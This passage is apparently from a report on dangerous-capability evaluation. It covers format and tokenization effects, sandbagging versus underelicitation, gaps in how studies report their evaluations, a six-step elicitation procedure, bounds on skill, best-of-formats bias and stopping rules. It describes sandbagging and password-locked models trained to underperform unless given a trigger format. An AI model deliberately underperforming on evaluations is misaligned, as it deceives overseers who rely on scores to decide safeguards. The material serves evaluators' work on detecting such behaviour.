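A model may also score low because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. In their template for arguments about cyber harm, Goemans and colleagues distinguish sandbagging from "prosaic underelicitation", in which the testers have not worked hard enough. A low score caused by notation or tokenization is prosaic underelicitation. Goemans and colleagues regarded sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024, but a year later the EU's Code included it among the risks that signatories must minimise.

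Failures caused by notation should follow a different pattern from failures caused by sandbagging. If notation is the cause, the model should also fail on harmless questions in that notation and succeed on dangerous ones in a better notation. If the model is sandbagging on dangerous subjects, it should do well on harmless questions and badly on dangerous ones in every notation. But a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would show the second pattern too, so evaluators can't use good results on harmless questions to distinguish sandbagging from ignorance.

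A higher score in a new format also doesn't prove that the original low score was accidental. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained models to answer poorly unless the prompt had a certain format, and those models would also have improved when the format changed. The higher score matters for decisions about safeguards, whatever caused the low one. The cause matters when testers decide what to try next, because better notation won't help with a model that holds back in every format.

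Fine-tuning helps with both problems. Goemans and colleagues consider it evidence against sandbagging but point out that it can fail, for instance if the training examples use a method that the model can't learn, even though it could solve the task another way. They also note that a state may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

### What published studies say about elicitation

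Readers can judge a failure only if they know how the testers ran the model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to extract the test details from the abstracts and, for about 4,800 papers, from the full text. Among the papers on models capable of reasoning, only 21.2 per cent of full texts (111 of 524) and 2.2 per cent of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. Only 18.4 per cent of full texts gave the date of the test.

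The omission matters because a model's score can depend heavily on its reasoning setting, as o4-mini's did on the game boards. Yet the conclusions in 52.5 per cent of the abstracts were about AI in general rather than the models tested.

Papers often omit the form of the questions as well. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that only 49.1 per cent gave the exact prompt. Without the prompt, nobody can check the notation, the option labels or the required answer format.

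Small losses can also compound. In the paper's illustration, nine settings that each preserve 95 per cent of a model's performance together preserve 63 per cent (0.95⁹), and nine that each preserve 90 per cent together preserve 39 per cent. The calculation assumes the losses are independent, but in practice a good setting can make up for a poor one. For example, more reasoning may compensate for an awkward notation.

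The audit measured what the papers disclosed and did not repeat their tests, so it can't show how many conclusions were wrong. It also covered academic research, while developers' reports on dangerous capabilities can be more detailed, as Meta's was. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting evaluations that covers details such as the model version, date, reasoning mode and tools. A report would also need to include sample questions exactly as the model received them, the rules for extracting answers, and the share of replies the scoring program could not read, so that readers could see the effects of the test's form.

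### A procedure for separating form from skill

The experiments in earlier sections suggest six steps. Suppose each question in a chemistry test gives a molecule in SMILES and asks for another in the same notation.

1. Write a control task with the same form but no specialist content. The model might have to copy a SMILES string of similar length and replace every Cl with Br. For an agent, the control could supply the correct commands and test only whether the model can get them to run. A control task would reveal a weakness such as GPT-5's difficulty with writing SMILES before a tester mistook it for ignorance of chemistry.

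2. Ask the same questions in equivalent notations and, if the model is open, with different token splits. Llama's gain on large sums came from a new split of identical text. A program such as FormatSpread can search the possible layouts more fairly than a tester who picks a few by hand. The tester also has to check that a new notation doesn't give away the answer, as InChI does when the question asks for the number of atoms.

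3. Let the model reason in writing before it answers, at its highest setting and with enough tokens to finish. It should put the answer into the required format only at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered most of its loss in JSON this way.

4. Provide code tools and the ordinary software of the field, so that the model doesn't have to count letters or convert notations unaided. The score then measures the model together with its tools, which is what a real user would have. Since tools have formatting requirements of their own, the control task should be run with them too.

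5. Fine-tune the model, beginning with the control task. If training on harmless strings raises the chemistry score, the gain can't come from new knowledge of chemistry. If it doesn't, the tester can continue with good chemistry examples that are not in the test. This second step is necessary because Greenblatt and colleagues found that training outside the locked subjects did little.

6. Read the transcripts of the failures. They may contain correct answers that the scoring program missed, as on Hugging Face's leaderboard, or sound reasoning behind a wrong answer, as in GPT-4 Turbo's crossword solutions. Some successes deserve a reading too, because flawed reasoning can also lead to a correct answer.

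Reading transcripts is last in the list, but testers can begin after the first run, and it often shows which of the other steps are worth the effort. METR asks testers to write down why each run fell short of the best possible score, so that outsiders can check the explanations.

METR recommends testing the elicitation procedure itself on a model whose abilities are already known, and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. If the procedure can't recover an ability that the testers know is there, its failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

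Outside evaluators often can't carry out all six steps, because companies rarely let them change the tokens or train the model. The Code's requirement of adequate access would help. That access includes, where appropriate, the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safety measures.

### Estimating skill from a control task

These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. A developer has decided to add safeguards if a model has the skill to answer more than 40 per cent of a set of dangerous questions. The model scores 30 per cent on 100 free-response questions, which leave little room for lucky guesses. On the control task, it handles the same form correctly 60 per cent of the time.

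Assume that the model gets a question right only if it both has the skill and handles the form. If the two are independent,

score = skill × form, so skill = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50 per cent.

This is above the threshold, although the score was below it. But independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the 100 questions divide like this:

| | Handles the form | Fails on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | 30 | between 0 and 40 |
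| Lacks the skill | 30 | the rest of the 40 |

The 40 questions in the last column don't measure the skill, because the model would get them wrong whether or not it had the skill. Its true level could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if it has the skill on none of them, to 70 per cent, if it has the skill on all of them. It exceeds the threshold if it has the skill on more than 10 of the 40.

The true level may well be below 50 per cent, because large molecules have long SMILES strings and often more complicated chemistry, so the same questions can be hard in both ways. It could also be above 50 per cent if the questions with the longest strings required the simplest chemistry.

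Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the control task also has 100 questions, the standard error of the 50 per cent estimate is about 9 points, even when the independence assumption holds. Neither the score of 30 nor the estimate of 50 is therefore enough to show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

Making the form easier is more informative than correcting for it afterwards. If s is the score and c is the success rate on the control task, then

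s ≤ skill ≤ s + (1 − c).

Suppose that a better notation raises the control rate to 95 per cent and the chemistry score to 45 per cent. Apart from chance, the skill lies between 45 and 50 per cent, which is above the threshold whether or not form and skill are independent. The upper limit will be too low, however, if the control task is less demanding in form than the real questions.

### The best of ten formats

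Trying many formats can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose that a model's true score is 50 per cent in every one of ten formats, and the tester runs each format on 100 questions. The standard error of each result is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If the ten results are independent, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true score. The bias is therefore

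1.54 × 5 ≈ 7.7 points.

The tester would report about 58 per cent for a model whose true score is 50 per cent in all ten formats. By the same calculation, the best run of a model with a true score of 35 per cent would average about 42 per cent, above a threshold of 40 per cent.

Testers can avoid this, as with token splits, by choosing the format on one set of questions and scoring it on another, where the luck that raised its first score does not carry over. METR's separate practice and test tasks serve this purpose. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the testers have fitted their methods too closely to the practice tasks.

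Testers usually run all ten formats on the same 100 questions, which makes the bias smaller. Part of the chance variation in a score comes from which questions are in the set, but an unusually easy set raises all ten scores together, so it doesn't help any one format win. Only the variation between runs on the same questions inflates the best score.

For example, suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other 50. Its true score is still 50 per cent, but the results on this fixed set vary with a standard deviation of only √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. The bias from picking the best of ten runs falls to about 4.6 points. If the model gave the same answers in every format, all ten results would be equal and there would be no bias.

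Repeating failed attempts can introduce a similar error. If a model succeeds half the time and the tester repeats every failure once, the score rises from 50 to 75 per cent by luck alone. Testers should repeat an attempt only when they can identify the fault that spoiled it, such as a crash or an unreadable answer. METR acknowledges that its method will overestimate a model's ability if testers treat real failures as spurious.

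### Deciding when to stop

One objection is that elicitation has no end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that there will always be another way to raise a score and leaves open how much effort is enough. A critic could always propose another format, so the developer of a harmless model could never finish proving that it is harmless. Developers could settle the matter by putting in more effort than any likely attacker would, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources.

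Goemans and colleagues reply that the amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. Testing whether a model helps unskilled attackers may need only limited elicitation, while testing whether it helps experts needs the best available methods. When testing for help to experts, testers should continue until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they should also know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement. The developer can allow for undiscovered methods by setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a moderate later improvement would not make the model dangerous.

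METR offers a more practical limit. Testers can stop working on the practice tasks once they have fixed the spurious failures and addressed the five most important causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. Another team can later try to beat the final score, which would show whether the first team stopped too early.

Diminishing returns can mislead, however, because they depend on what the testers have tried. A team that only reworded its instructions to Llama might never have discovered the gain from regrouping digits. A plateau is better evidence of what the model can do after the team has changed the notation, the reasoning limit and the tools, and has tried fine-tuning.

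The objection applies less to form effects than to elicitation in general. Once a model handles the form of the questions 98 per cent of the time, fixing the remaining form errors can add at most about 2 points to its score, as long as the control task is a fair match for the test. A better agent program or more training could still add much more, and only a safety margin can allow for that.

No common standard exists for the size of the margin. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies they reviewed use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company's stopping rule is equally vague, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped because the work was finished or because the score was convenient. Publishing the rule before the test would let them check.
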